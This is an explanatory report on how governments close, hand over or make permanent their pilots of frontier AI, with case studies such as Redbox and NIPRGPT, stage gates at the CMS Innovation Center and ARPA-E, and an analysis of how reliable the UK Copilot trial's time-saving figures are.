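# Government-run pilots of frontier AI: when to close them, hand them over or make them permanent

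## What is a government-run pilot of frontier AI, and how can it end?

A pilot runs a technology with real users for a limited time to inform a decision about wider use. It is government-run when a public body operates it and controls who uses the system and when it stops, even if a company supplied some of the parts. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, together with the services built on them. Since 2024 governments have used pilots to give civil servants, soldiers and members of the public access to such models. The government eventually has to close each pilot, pass the work to private firms or keep it as a permanent public operation.

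The choice can be awkward even when people like the tool. The Incubator for AI, a team of engineers inside the British government, built a chat tool called Redbox to help civil servants summarise and redraft official documents. Departments had no approved chatbot at the time, and the Cabinet Office banned ChatGPT, according to *Redbox*, a transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. More than 6,000 civil servants used Redbox before the team announced the tool's closure on its *Insights* page in October 2025. The following spring, the minister for digital government, Ian Murray, wrote that several tools his department had closed, including Redbox, "are now superseded by more modern, widely available platforms", as quoted in Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). The trade department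 had adapted the Redbox code for its own staff and kept it running.

### What counts as a pilot

Two things make a pilot: real users, and a decision that is still open.

A laboratory prototype lacks a pilot's users, so engineers can learn from it whether a system works on inputs they chose, but not what people will do with it. For example, DSIT's risk register for Redbox noted that some staff ignored the document features and used only the chat, and that they might expect it to work like a search engine, which it was not.

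A demonstration shows a system to people who might pay for it or approve it, so its makers pick cases that make it look good. James Lowe of the Incubator for AI described the result for a team: "You have kudos but no users." Real projects mix the aims of a demonstration and a pilot, as NIPRGPT did, a chatbot that the US Air Force opened to its staff in June 2024. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*, a spokesperson called it a pathfinder for showing the value of generative AI (AI that writes text or makes images on request) and also credited it with collecting real usage data for the Pentagon's later plans. Some 700,000 people used it, so a pilot can be large.

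In the first phase of a roll-out, people use the system but the organisation has already decided to adopt it. *What is the difference between a trial and a pilot*, from the Association for Project Management (APM), reserves the word "trial" for this case, where the aim is to manage the risks of introducing the system. Governments often blur the distinction. Jowell (2003), in *Trying It Out*, a review for the Cabinet Office, proposed keeping the word "pilot" for rigorous early evaluation before national roll-out. According to the policy research unit PIRU, many British pilots did not meet this standard, because nobody evaluated them or because ministers decided before the evaluators reported. A government may also hope to expand a system without having decided to. The ultimate aim for Redbox was access for every civil servant in the country, according to BBC's *AI chatbot for civil servants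 moves a step closer*, but the government still closed it.

In the United States the label has legal consequences. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for federal agencies, classes an AI use as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must then apply a list of safeguards, such as testing before deployment and an impact assessment, or stop using the system. In its memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, OMB exempts pilots from this list on four conditions:

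- the pilot is of limited scale and duration;
- the agency's chief AI officer has certified it, and the agency tracks the certification centrally;
- people who may interact with the system can opt in and out where possible, with enough notice to make an informed choice;
- the agency applies the safeguards anyway where practicable.

The conditions don't limit how many users a pilot can have or how many months it can last. An agency therefore carries a lighter burden if it calls its system a pilot than if it calls it deployed, which gives it a reason to delay changing the label.

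A pilot can also help government decide who should provide a service. The Cabinet Office's *Testing and piloting services guidance note* (2021) places piloting within the wider assessment of whether government should provide a service itself or buy it, a choice officials used to call "make or buy". An AI service has several layers, and the answer can differ for each.

### The four layers of an AI service

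The model is the trained system that produces the answers, and it usually runs in a cloud company's data centres. The application built on top of it provides the screen and log-in, handles documents and sends the model instructions with each question. The public service around them consists of the staff, training, rules, data protection and support that make an organisation answerable for what the tool does.

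The state rarely owns all four. For Redbox, DSIT rented models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and computers from Amazon. Its own engineers wrote the application, which they described as "the thinnest possible wrapper" around the models, and published the code for anyone to copy. DSIT also ran the service: its data protection officer approved the tool, users rated answers with one to five stars, and the team reviewed the ratings every month. The department answered "No" under external supplier involvement on its transparency form. That is accurate for the application but misleading for the system as a whole, since four companies supplied the models and computers.

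Because the layers have different owners, they can end in different ways. When a government closes a service on a rented model, the model stays on the market and the government only has to end a contract. A government can also lose the model while it still wants the service. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counted 25 federal uses that mentioned Claude, and reported that the Trump administration had since ordered agencies to drop their contracts with Anthropic after the company's dispute with the Pentagon. An agency that wanted to keep one of those services had to find another model for it. A government is less exposed to this if it uses an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers, but it then has to run or rent the computers.

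A pilot is government-run if the government controls the service. Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, developed an AI assistant with Anthropic. In *Government Departments*, a written answer to Parliament, Murray (2026) said that GDS was carrying out the pilot and that an evaluation would follow, so the pilot counts as government-run. A department that buys licences for a company's chatbot is a customer, because the company operates the system and can change or withdraw it.

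### How pilots end

A pilot can end by being retired, replaced with a bought product, sold or leased, spun out, adopted by another public body, or converted to a permanent service. It can also drift, which means it continues without anyone deciding its future.

Retirement is planned closure, and the plan has to cover users, data, code and contracts. Alongside Redbox, DSIT closed Parlex, which searched decades of parliamentary debate; Medguard, a support tool for pharmacists; and Caddy, a chatbot for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice. Murray said the department would publish what it had learned and move the teams to areas such as social housing and education.

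When a government replaces a pilot with a bought product, the change looks like retirement to the pilot's developers but like an upgrade, or at least a new log-in, to its users. The Air Force shut NIPRGPT on 31 December 2025, three weeks after the Pentagon unveiled GenAI.mil, a department-wide chatbot that launched with Google's Gemini. NIPRGPT reportedly ran on customised versions of commercial models, including Gemini, so the underlying models may have changed less than the application did.

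Replacement is one form of handover, the transfer of a state-run operation or its assets to private firms. The older forms are sale, lease and spin-out. In a spin-out, the staff and technology leave government together as a new company. The US government sold its wartime synthetic rubber plants and turned its uranium enrichment business into a private company. Both had factories a buyer could take over. A pilot like Redbox has much less to sell, because the models and computers belong to others and the code is already free. That leaves its users, the record of what they asked for, and the people who know how to run it. If the state had trained its own model for a pilot, it could sell that too.

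Part of Redbox survived because another public body adopted it. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes how the Department for Business and Trade got a copy running within a month in 2024, helped by shared code and a staff secondment. Over two years, its version diverged from the original as the department adapted it to particular jobs, such as checking submissions to ministers and extracting company information from internal databases. When the Incubator for AI retired its own code in December 2025, the department kept its version running, and later renamed it DBT Assist because users still expected the central government product. This kind of ending depends on open code and on a second department with engineers to maintain it.

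Conversion turns a pilot into a permanent public operation with its own budget, staff and legal basis. It may become part of a department or a government corporation, a publicly owned body that sells a service and keeps business-style accounts. GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions from the public about tax, benefits and visas, is moving in this direction. More than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions in two public pilots over 18 months, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the results gave its developers the confidence to start opening access more widely. The Incubator for AI's Extract, which turns old planning documents into digital records, has been open to every local planning authority in England since June 2026. Wide access is not the same as conversion, because a service can be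 available nationwide and still depend on temporary funding.

Pilots can drift, running on without a decision about their future. They typically have separate budgets and sit outside the routine work of the organisation that hosts them. *Policy pilots as public sector projects*, a chapter by evaluators of British health and care pilots, lists difficulty in sustaining change after the pilot as one result of this separation. In early 2025 Redbox had 2,000 users and was adding about 150 a week, while DSIT was still discussing a plan for managing it as a continuing service. The decision on Redbox came within the year, but other pilots can wait much longer, with users who depend on them and no owner who has promised to pay. Stage gates, the scheduled decision points at which a project must meet stated criteria to receive its next funding, exist partly to prevent this.

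### How many there are

The fullest official count of government AI uses comes from the United States, where agencies must list theirs every year. A "use case" is a specific scenario in which an agency uses AI, so a chatbot for tens of thousands of staff and a script for one laboratory each count once. The consolidated list for 2025, which OMB published in April 2026, has 3,611 use cases, of which 1,818 "have been deployed or piloted", according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

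The second figure is too high, or at least stated too confidently. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, rebuilt from OMB's data file, gives the number of entries at each stage. The table uses the stages that OMB defined for agencies in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025).

| Stage | Meaning | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | in development or acquisition | 1,479 |
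| Pilot | in limited test or pilot use | 440 |
| Deployed | in active use, or authorised for it | 1,040 |
| Retired | in the previous year's inventory, discontinued since | 314 |
| No stage given | | 338 |

Pilots and deployed systems total 1,480. The official figure of 1,818 is exactly 338 higher, so it almost certainly includes every entry whose stage the agency left blank. It is safe to say that about 1,500 uses were running, 440 of them as pilots.

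Growth figures need the same care. Some outlets reported a 105% rise from 1,757 uses in 2024. Others started from a later 2024 total of 2,133, which FedScoop reported, and got about 70%. Part of either rise comes from a change in what was counted. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started listing research projects it had previously left out (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

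Most of these systems are not frontier AI, since the inventory also covers older techniques such as image recognition and forecasting. The best guide to frontier AI's share is *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report on 11 agencies by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress. Generative AI made up 32 of the agencies' 571 AI uses in 2023 and 282 of 1,110, about a quarter, in 2024. If a quarter of the 440 pilots in 2025 were generative, that would be about 110. This is a guess, and probably a low one because the share was rising fast.

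The inventory still has large gaps. It excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, so NIPRGPT, with its 700,000 users, never appeared in it. Agencies may also report 20 common uses of commercial software collectively. These include drafting documents and summarising long reports, which made up most of what Redbox did. An agency that switches from its own chatbot to a commercial one can therefore replace an individual entry with a tick on a form. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government* (2026) criticises the entries for their lack of detail, as they are typically a single sentence.

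The worst gap in the evidence on endings is that OMB does not ask agencies why a use ended or what replaced it. The 314 retired entries may include projects that never reached a user, and agencies can drop them from the list after one year. The inventory does contain a hint about handover. Among entries that report how a use was developed, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that in-house development and contracting are about even for uses not yet deployed, but contractors had a part in 72% of deployed ones. Brookings suggests that agencies may be able to build pilots but need vendors to scale them, or that the newer projects may rely more on in-house staff. Deciding between these explanations would require tracking the same projects over several years, but some agencies do not give their entries the permanent identifiers needed to do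 so.

Britain has no equivalent total. Murray told Parliament in February 2026 that no single mechanism counts every AI tool in use across government. The nearest substitute is the set of transparency records, such as the one for Redbox. Teams must commit to publishing a record before they receive money for any tool the rules cover.

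## What do stage gates require, and how many pilots pass them?

Agencies do not have to explain why an AI use ended, so the federal inventory does not show how many AI pilots succeeded. The best record of how often government pilots pass comes from American health care, where Congress set the standard for passing in law in 2010. By January 2025, officials had tested 70 new ways of paying for care and expanded four of them nationwide. People who have run or studied the programme disagree about whether four is too few.

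### The parts of a gate

A stage gate has four parts: criteria that officials set before the results arrive, evidence on whether the pilot met them, a named person or body to make the decision, and a default outcome if the pilot falls short or nobody decides.

A team that picks its success criteria after the pilot can usually find some measure on which it did well. If nobody plans what evidence to collect, the figures from before the pilot may be gone by the time anyone wants a comparison. A pilot tends to continue without a decision if nobody is named to make one. The default, meaning what happens if nobody acts, probably matters most, because it settles whether critics have to argue for stopping a pilot that staff and users like or supporters have to argue for renewing it.

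Gates also limit how much a government loses on bad ideas. *Don't Let Fear of Failure Stifle American Energy Innovation*, from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, recommends spreading the risk of energy projects over several stages, with clear criteria for advancing. Suppose a government has ten ideas that would cost £5 million each to carry through, and £1 million is enough to find out whether an idea works. If three work, a gate after the first million cuts the total from £50 million to £22 million (ten trials at £1 million, plus £4 million for each of the three), but only if someone stops the other seven.

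The most useful official checklist for criteria and evidence comes from GAO's *DATA Act* (2016), an audit of a pilot that was meant to cut paperwork for recipients of federal grants and contracts. GAO listed five leading practices for designing a pilot:

- set clear and measurable objectives;
- state the method and the data, including when staff will collect the data and what they will compare the results with;
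- set criteria for judging whether the lessons will hold on a larger scale;
- plan who will analyse the data, when and how, so that the results can inform the decision on wider use;
- consult the people affected at every stage, from design to assessment.

The pilot that GAO was auditing did poorly against this list. OMB, which now writes the rules for federal AI pilots, was in charge of it. On the grants side, five of the six tests had clear objectives, but only one plan had specific details on whether the findings would apply outside the pilot. Officials said they had since revised it. On the contracts side, the plan did not specify a method, the types of data to collect or how to analyse them. Contractors and other interested groups had repeatedly asked for details of the design but had not received them.

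GAO's five practices cover who will analyse the data, but not who will decide the pilot's future or what happens if no one decides. An agency could follow all five and still let its pilot continue without a decision.

### The British service phases

Britain puts its gates between phases. The Service Manual, which GDS maintains for all departments, divides the life of a digital service into five.

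| Phase | What the team does | What it has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Studies the users and their problem, and builds nothing | Is the problem worth solving? |
| Alpha | Builds rough prototypes and tests the riskiest assumptions | Is any of these ideas worth building properly? |
| Beta | Builds the real service, and opens it first to invited users (private beta) and then to anyone (public beta) | Does it work for real users, safely and reliably? |
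| Live | Runs the service and keeps improving it | Do people still need it? |
| Retirement | Closes the service and deals with its users and data | Where will users go instead? |

Most departments use "pilot" to mean roughly a beta. Assessors from outside the team review larger public services at the end of alpha, before public beta and before live. They use the 14-point Service Standard, which includes understanding users' needs, making the service usable by everyone, protecting privacy and defining what success looks like. Each gate therefore has fixed criteria and a named decision-maker.

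By default, a team that falls well short has to fix the problems and come back for another assessment, which delays the service but does not close it. Some services have carried the beta label for years. There is also no assessment for moving a service from live to retirement. The standard is mainly a test of quality, which isn't enough to settle a pilot's future. Redbox shows that a tool can work well and still lose its purpose when commercial products catch up.

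### A gate written into law

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and some disabled Americans, and oversees Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. Medicare tested new ways of paying for care long before 2010, but Congress generally had to act before the agency could adopt one that worked. In the Affordable Care Act of 2010, Congress created the CMS Innovation Center, gave it $10 billion for its first decade and each decade after, and let the health secretary expand successful pilots without new legislation. The center calls its pilots "models" (unrelated to AI models). In a typical model, a group of doctors and hospitals earns a bonus if its patients cost Medicare less than expected.

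The statute sets one gate for keeping a pilot open and another for expanding it nationwide (full text in the Social Security Administration's *Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation*).

Once testing has begun, the secretary must end or change a pilot unless the secretary expects it to improve care without raising spending, cut spending without harming care, or improve care and cut spending. The chief actuary of CMS, who forecasts the programmes' costs, must certify the part about spending. The secretary may end a pilot at any time, but may not require it to pay for itself from the start.

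To go national, a pilot has to meet three conditions:

- the secretary expects expansion to cut spending without reducing the quality of care, or to improve quality without increasing spending;
- the chief actuary certifies that expansion would reduce net spending on the programme, or at least not increase it;
- the secretary determines that expansion would not deny or limit anyone's coverage or benefits.

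Even then, the secretary can choose not to expand the pilot. The center must also evaluate every pilot and publish the results. This gate has criteria, evidence, two named deciders and a default of closure or redesign, which is more than most pilots have.

The law does not define how sure the actuary has to be. Officials in the actuary's office told GAO that they would certify a pilot if they thought it had a 90 to 95 percent chance of reducing federal spending (GAO, *CMS Innovation Center*, 2026). If the errors in an estimate follow a normal distribution, a 90 percent chance of real savings requires an estimated saving about 1.3 times its standard error, and 95 percent requires about 1.6 times. A pilot with an estimated saving of $100 million and a standard error of $80 million has about an 89 percent chance of saving money, so it would narrowly fail, although an official who cared only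 about the average outcome would expand it. In practice, the actuary's office also weighs other evidence and the differences between the test and the national version.

How officials count spending matters as much as how sure they have to be. A programme that prevents disease may keep people alive for longer, and Medicare then pays for more years of care. Patrick Conway, then a senior CMS official, wrote in a memo to the chief actuary that the agency had decided to leave these costs out of the test. If CMS had counted them, a prevention programme could have failed the test because it extended people's lives.

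### Four out of seventy

The center committed $11.4 billion from 2011 to 2024. Of its 70 pilots, 46 had finished by January 2025 and 24 were still running. Four passed, and GAO gives details on each.

| Pilot | What it tested | Savings during the test | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneer Accountable Care Organizations, 2012–2016 | Experienced groups of doctors and hospitals took more responsibility for their patients' costs | $384 million in the first two years | CMS built parts of it into a permanent Medicare programme |
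| Diabetes Prevention Program, 2012–2015 | Coaching for people at high risk of diabetes | $2,650 per person over 15 months | National version from 2018 |
| Ambulance prior authorization, 2014–2020 | Approval in advance for repeated non-emergency journeys | $1 billion over five years | Extended nationwide from 2020 |
| Home health value-based purchasing, 2016–2020 | Rewards for home-care agencies that offered better care | $949 million | Compulsory national version from 2022 |

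Four of the 46 finished pilots passed, or about 9 percent. This is a fairer rate than four out of all 70, about 6 percent, because the other 24 are still running. Those 24 include the national versions of two of the successes, and most of the rest had not yet had a full chance to pass.

Passing did not guarantee that the savings would last. The actuary certified the diabetes programme in March 2016, and CMS's *CMMI Model Certifications* also lists a recertification in November 2017. By 2021 only 4,848 Medicare patients had taken part in the national version, and evaluators had found no evidence that it saved Medicare money. The certification was based on total savings of only about $10 million in the original pilot.

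The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, predicted in 2010 that the center would produce net savings. After reviewing evaluations of 49 pilots, CBO (2023) estimated that the center as a whole had instead increased federal spending by $5.4 billion from 2011 to 2020, about 0.1 percent of net Medicare spending. The center spent $7.9 billion on running the pilots, which reduced spending on care by only $2.6 billion, a quarter of the reduction CBO had expected. CBO had assumed that the center would find pilots that saved money at a steady rate and close the rest, but certifications slowed after the first two.

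The estimate has a wide margin of error. KFF, a health policy research organisation, points out in *The CBO Report That Didn’t Roar* that CBO left out the Medicare Shared Savings Program, the permanent scheme for groups of doctors and hospitals that take responsibility for costs. CBO thinks this scheme has produced small net savings. The center did not create it, but the center's pilots influenced its design. On the other side, evaluators may have missed some of the center's overheads.

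A programme in which few pilots pass can nearly pay for itself over time, as CBO's forecast for 2021 to 2030 shows. CBO expects the pilots that never pass to add about $8.0 billion to spending, much as they did in the first decade. It expects the certified ones to save $6.8 billion, up from $2.6 billion, because there will be more of them and the earlier ones will run for the full ten years. The net cost is about $1.3 billion (figures are rounded).

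### Strict gate, weak ideas or too high a bar?

Abe Sutton, who runs the center in the second Trump administration, defends the low pass rate. "I think having that standard is a good thing," he said, as quoted in Healthcare Dive, though he would also like to certify more pilots.

Liz Fowler, who ran the Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation from 2021 to 2025, thinks the test for expanding its pilots often made success impossible. Penn LDI's *Addressing Medical Affordability Without Compromising Care* reports on a talk she gave at the University of Pennsylvania. In it, she describes visiting sites where care was improving, but the pilot then ended and a favourable evaluation came out two years later. The pilots often ran for five years, so doctors had to invest at the start and hope for a return within that time. The actuary also counted the savings that Medicare shared with them as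 a cost.

Hammond, in *How to Reform the CMS Innovation Center*, blames the design of the pilots. He works at the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank that favours market competition in health care, and he would close the center if reform fails. He mainly objects that most pilots were voluntary, so doctors joined when they expected to gain and left when they began to lose. His best example is a cancer care pilot that cut spending by 2.1 percent per episode of treatment but lost Medicare $639 million, because CMS paid more to attract and reward the practices than the pilot saved.

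CBO's figures fit weak pilot designs better than a gate that turned away good pilots. Of the 49 pilots CBO reviewed, only six had statistically significant savings, and four of those were certified, so the actuary's bar can have blocked at most two with clear savings. It could still have blocked some with probable savings, such as those with an 80 percent chance. But CBO added up the results of all the pilots, significant or not, and nearly all of the $2.6 billion reduction in spending on care seems to have come from the certified ones. Together, the others left that spending roughly unchanged, so the cost of running them was not recovered.

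Fowler is more convincing about the length of the tests than about the accounting. Medicare pays the doctors' bonuses, so it is hard to see how a test of net spending could ignore them. But CMS has noted that primary-care pilots may need longer to show savings, because prevention takes years to reduce spending. The five-year window may have been too short to show some successes of this kind, though nobody knows how many.

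Critics and official reviewers agree that volunteers distort pilot results. GAO found that 22 of the 24 running pilots were voluntary, and that the dropout rate among health care organisations in 18 finished pilots ranged from zero to 78 percent. Those that left often cited losses or the prospect of taking on financial risk. Volunteers also distort the results of AI pilots. Three of the four successful health care pilots were voluntary, but the center proposed three compulsory pilots in 2025, its highest number in a single year.

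Congress also allowed a pilot to go national if it improved care without costing more, but CMS has never expanded one mainly on that ground. In its first decade the center designed its pilots chiefly to cut spending, and its evaluators relied on billing records, which show what treatment patients received but little about how they fared. If most pilots left spending roughly unchanged, the case for expanding them depended on whether they improved care, and the center had not collected the evidence to tell. CBO did not examine quality either. Both sides therefore conclude more than the record supports, which is that few of these pilots saved money and that how many would have passed on quality is unknown.

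### What happened to the ones that failed

The duty to end or change failing pilots is weaker than it looks, because the secretary can keep almost any pilot going by changing it. Congress also barred courts from reviewing these decisions, so nobody outside the government can sue to enforce the duty. CBO thought the center could save more by closing pilots sooner when interim results showed no savings.

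In March 2025, after the change of administration, CMS announced that it would stop four pilots by the end of the year and not go ahead with two others it had planned (American Hospital Association, *CMS Innovation Center to end four payment models early*, 2025). One of the four, Making Care Primary, had started only in 2024. CMS said it needed approaches that fitted its legal mandate and would "produce savings", as quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *CMS Innovation Center Ending Several Payment Models Early* (2025). This was the criterion in the statute, but the timing suggests that the new team's priorities also played a part.

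Parts of some pilots survived even though the pilots were not expanded. Nine of the 24 pilots running in January 2025 were successors that reused parts of earlier ones. CMS also moved some parts straight into Medicare. One pilot paid small and rural groups of doctors in advance so that they could hire staff and buy equipment. It was never certified, although it was one of the six with significant savings. In 2023, CMS added similar advance payments to the Medicare Shared Savings Program. The center also published another pilot's questionnaire for identifying patients' social needs, which any clinic can use.

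The health department says every test produced important learning and investment, including those that did not meet the criteria for expansion (HHS, 2024). An agency could say that of almost any of its own pilots, and the kidney-care pilots show how hard the claim is to check. CMS reports that successful elements of its first kidney pilot, which ran from 2015 to 2021, went into two later ones. CMS then closed one of those two early in 2025 and launched a new pilot on transplants that built on both. After ten years, the kidney pilots have led to more pilots but no national programme. CMS may be patiently refining a hard idea, or it may be drifting from one pilot to the next under new names. A gate that allows redesign needs some limit on the number of attempts, which this one lacks.

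### Go/no-go milestones at ARPA-E

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) funds risky energy technology that companies are unlikely to pay for alone. Its projects are not pilots, because it pays others to do research and does not run services. But it uses stage gates more often than almost any other public body, and researchers have studied its internal records.

Congress made ARPA-E's director responsible for ending programmes that miss their goals. The National Academies' *Overview of ARPA-E* describes how staff plan a series of milestones before funding begins, working backwards from the result they hope for. Some milestones are go/no-go points, which have a yes-or-no answer and typically begin early in the second year. Research teams tend to propose targets they know they can hit, and the agency pushes them towards targets at the edge of what is possible. After a go/no-go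 review, ARPA-E can continue, redirect, suspend or end the project, or pause it until more data arrive. The agency sets aside a project's full budget at the start, so a team that meets its milestones does not have to worry about next year's appropriation.

ARPA-E ended only 25 of 440 completed projects early, or about 6 percent, according to the National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, which covers the agency's first six years. The Innovation Center's pass rate is also 6 percent, but this is a coincidence. The Innovation Center's actuary decides whether the whole country should adopt something, while an ARPA-E manager decides whether a team should get another few months.

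ARPA-E programme directors rated each project green, yellow or red every quarter. A red rating meant the project had missed significant milestones and might not recover. About 7 percent of ratings were red, and 39 percent of projects were rated red at least once, but only about one in 18 projects ended early. ARPA-E had no rule for terminating a project after a set number of red quarters. A red project was still red in the next quarter about two-thirds of the time, but some recovered after several red quarters and finished.

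Managers preferred to change the milestones. At least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and this undercounts the changes because the database did not record edits to existing milestones. On average, projects gained half a year and $0.2 million. When a team missed a target, the director tried to find out why and might then lower, postpone or drop it. If a team hit its targets easily, the director might raise the later ones.

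Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, found some evidence that staff did not simply relax the gates whenever a project needed it. Staff changed projects more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that staff had shortened or cut were also less likely to produce early research results than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. This is consistent with staff picking out the weaker projects, but cuts can also disrupt work that was going well. Without a control group, these explanations can't be separated, and nobody can know what the 25 terminated projects would have achieved. The National Academies committee relied on the same two researchers for its statistics, so the two sources are not independent.

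The case for ARPA-E's flexibility rests on Manso's distinction between improving a known technology and looking for a new one, which the National Academies committee cites. Strict rules for ending failing projects suit improvements. The search for a new technology needs tolerance for early failure and a long horizon, because people who expect quick termination will only try safe ideas. On this reasoning, a drafting assistant built on a rented model should face a strict gate with a short deadline. A government trying to train its own frontier model has more reason to revise its targets, as long as someone outside the team approves each change.

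### Gates for AI

Few AI pilots face a test like the Innovation Center's. In the United States, OMB's memorandum M-25-21 sets requirements mostly at the start of a pilot, when the chief AI officer certifies a high-impact pilot as exempt from the full safeguards. It leaves agencies to decide what counts as success.

The harder gate comes when a high-impact system stops being a pilot and loses its exemption. The agency must then stop using the system if it cannot meet the safeguards, which also include staff training and human oversight, although the chief AI officer can waive particular safeguards with a written justification. This makes stopping the default, but the criteria all concern risk, so a tool can meet every one of them without saving staff any time. A chatbot that helps staff draft emails is usually not high-impact, so its agency can make it permanent without passing any gate in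 the memo.

South Korea built elimination rounds into its national foundation-model contest, which is a subsidy scheme for companies rather than a government-run pilot. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and Upstage, and gave them support that included computing power and data. The aim was a Korean model with at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading ones. The ministry planned to review the teams about every six months and drop one each time until two remained.

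The first review, in January 2026, combined benchmark tests (40 points), expert judgement (35) and users' ratings (25). NC AI was eliminated because of its score. Naver Cloud scored well enough to stay, but the ministry disqualified it for lack of independence because it had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model. The ministry had planned to eliminate only one team, so it reopened the contest and in February added a start-up, Motif Technologies, bringing the total to four teams.

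This gate had a named decider, a date and a default that the ministry enforced even against one of the country's largest technology companies. Its criteria were less clear. After the teams had presented their work, developers were still arguing about what counted as a model built from scratch. After the first cut, the late entry kept the field at least as large as the ministry had planned, but one of the four teams had not faced the same review as the others.

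Britain's AI Exemplars programme, which the government set out in August 2025, had a much looser gate. It covered many AI projects across departments, with central support from GDS and DSIT. Ten months later, GDS's *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) reported that departments could pilot AI well but that moving beyond pilots was "slow and resource intensive". Tools in the probation service had summarised more than 150,000 meetings, and an NHS fund for AI diagnosis had supported millions of scans. Teams kept having trouble with the same tasks, such as showing value early, buying what they needed and preparing their data. Departments were also doing similar work without coordinating it.

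GDS concluded that the centre of government should remove these shared obstacles once, instead of project by project, and back a smaller number of large programmes. It gave a national AI tutoring programme and wider use of AI diagnosis in the NHS as examples. The Innovation Center's leaders had also decided to run fewer pilots, after overlapping ones gave the same hospitals conflicting incentives.

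The Exemplars review is weak evidence on gates. GDS was judging a programme it had helped to run, and it did not publish how many projects advanced, stalled or closed, or what they had to show to advance. Its account does suggest that many pilots stopped growing for reasons that a pass mark would not have fixed. A probation tool can do everything its designers hoped and still have no contract or budget for a national version. The Innovation Center's successful pilots could expand because Congress had already given the secretary the power to expand them, whereas British AI teams have to find the money and the contract for each project. Running fewer, larger programmes should make that easier, but each decision to continue will involve more money and carry more political weight, so ministers will find it harder to say no.

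## How far can the results of an AI pilot be trusted?

The officials who decide an AI pilot's future usually see its results as one or two headline numbers. For the British government's trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs, the number was 26 minutes saved per person per day. When Medicare tested new ways of paying for care, evaluators could look for savings in billing records. Time saved on writing an email leaves no such record, so the Copilot figure is based on what civil servants reported in a survey. The figure may be roughly right, but the trial's design makes it impossible to tell.

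### One Copilot trial, two evaluations

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes a pilot that ran in twelve public bodies from 30 September to 31 December 2024, with licences for 20,000 staff. Near the end, the organisers surveyed users and got 7,115 replies. Each respondent picked a range for the time they saved on an average day, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The organisers replaced each range with its midpoint, counted the top one as 60 minutes and took the average. The result was 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year.

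People who answered the survey were probably keener users than those who didn't. Only 2 percent of respondents had never used Copilot, but usage data showed that about 20 percent of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If active users who didn't answer the survey saved as much time as those who did, and inactive users saved none, the average saving across all licences would be about 21 minutes. If only respondents saved any time, it would be 9 minutes.

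The survey is good evidence that staff liked Copilot, since 82 percent of respondents did not want to go back to working without it. It cannot show how long the same work would have taken without Copilot, because the organisers did not measure a similar group of staff who lacked it. The organisers also said they could not identify how staff spent the time they saved. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament (2025) nevertheless described the methodology as "robust".

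One of the twelve bodies, the Department for Business and Trade, studied its own 1,000 licences more carefully. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), staff kept a diary for a week in November, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The evaluators received 300 usable diaries. They counted the time spent on a task as a loss if the person had not used Copilot's output or had done the task only because they had Copilot, which the cross-government survey had not done.

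This correction greatly reduced the estimated savings. Generating images went from saving 1.5 hours per task to losing half an hour, and the saving from brainstorming fell from 2.1 hours to 0.5. Weighted by the number of tasks of each kind, the average saving falls from about 63 minutes per task to about 27, leaving out proofreading, for which the department gives only the corrected figure. The correction is arguably too harsh on new tasks, since a brainstorm that nobody would otherwise have held can still be useful, but without it the estimate would include time saved on work that nobody needed.

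The diary keepers recorded nearly five tasks a week each, so the corrected saving comes to about 25 minutes per working day, almost the same as the cross-government figure of 26 minutes. This is only limited support for that figure, because both numbers depend on people guessing how long a task would have taken without Copilot, and in both studies about two-thirds of licence holders did not reply.

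To check the guesses, the department watched 11 people do short fictional tasks. Six had Copilot and five did not, and each person did two of the four tasks. An analyst marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
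| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Data analysis in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

The Department for Business and Trade concluded that bias had little effect on the time savings, because these sessions showed similar trends to the diaries. That conclusion is generous, since diary keepers thought Copilot saved them over half an hour on data analysis, whereas the people under observation were slower with it and made more mistakes. The slides are more worrying for anyone who relies on time savings alone, because Copilot users finished almost eight minutes sooner but their work was much less accurate. If a colleague has to fix the slides, one person saves time by using up another's. However, with two or three people in each group, one unusually good or bad worker could produce any of these differences.

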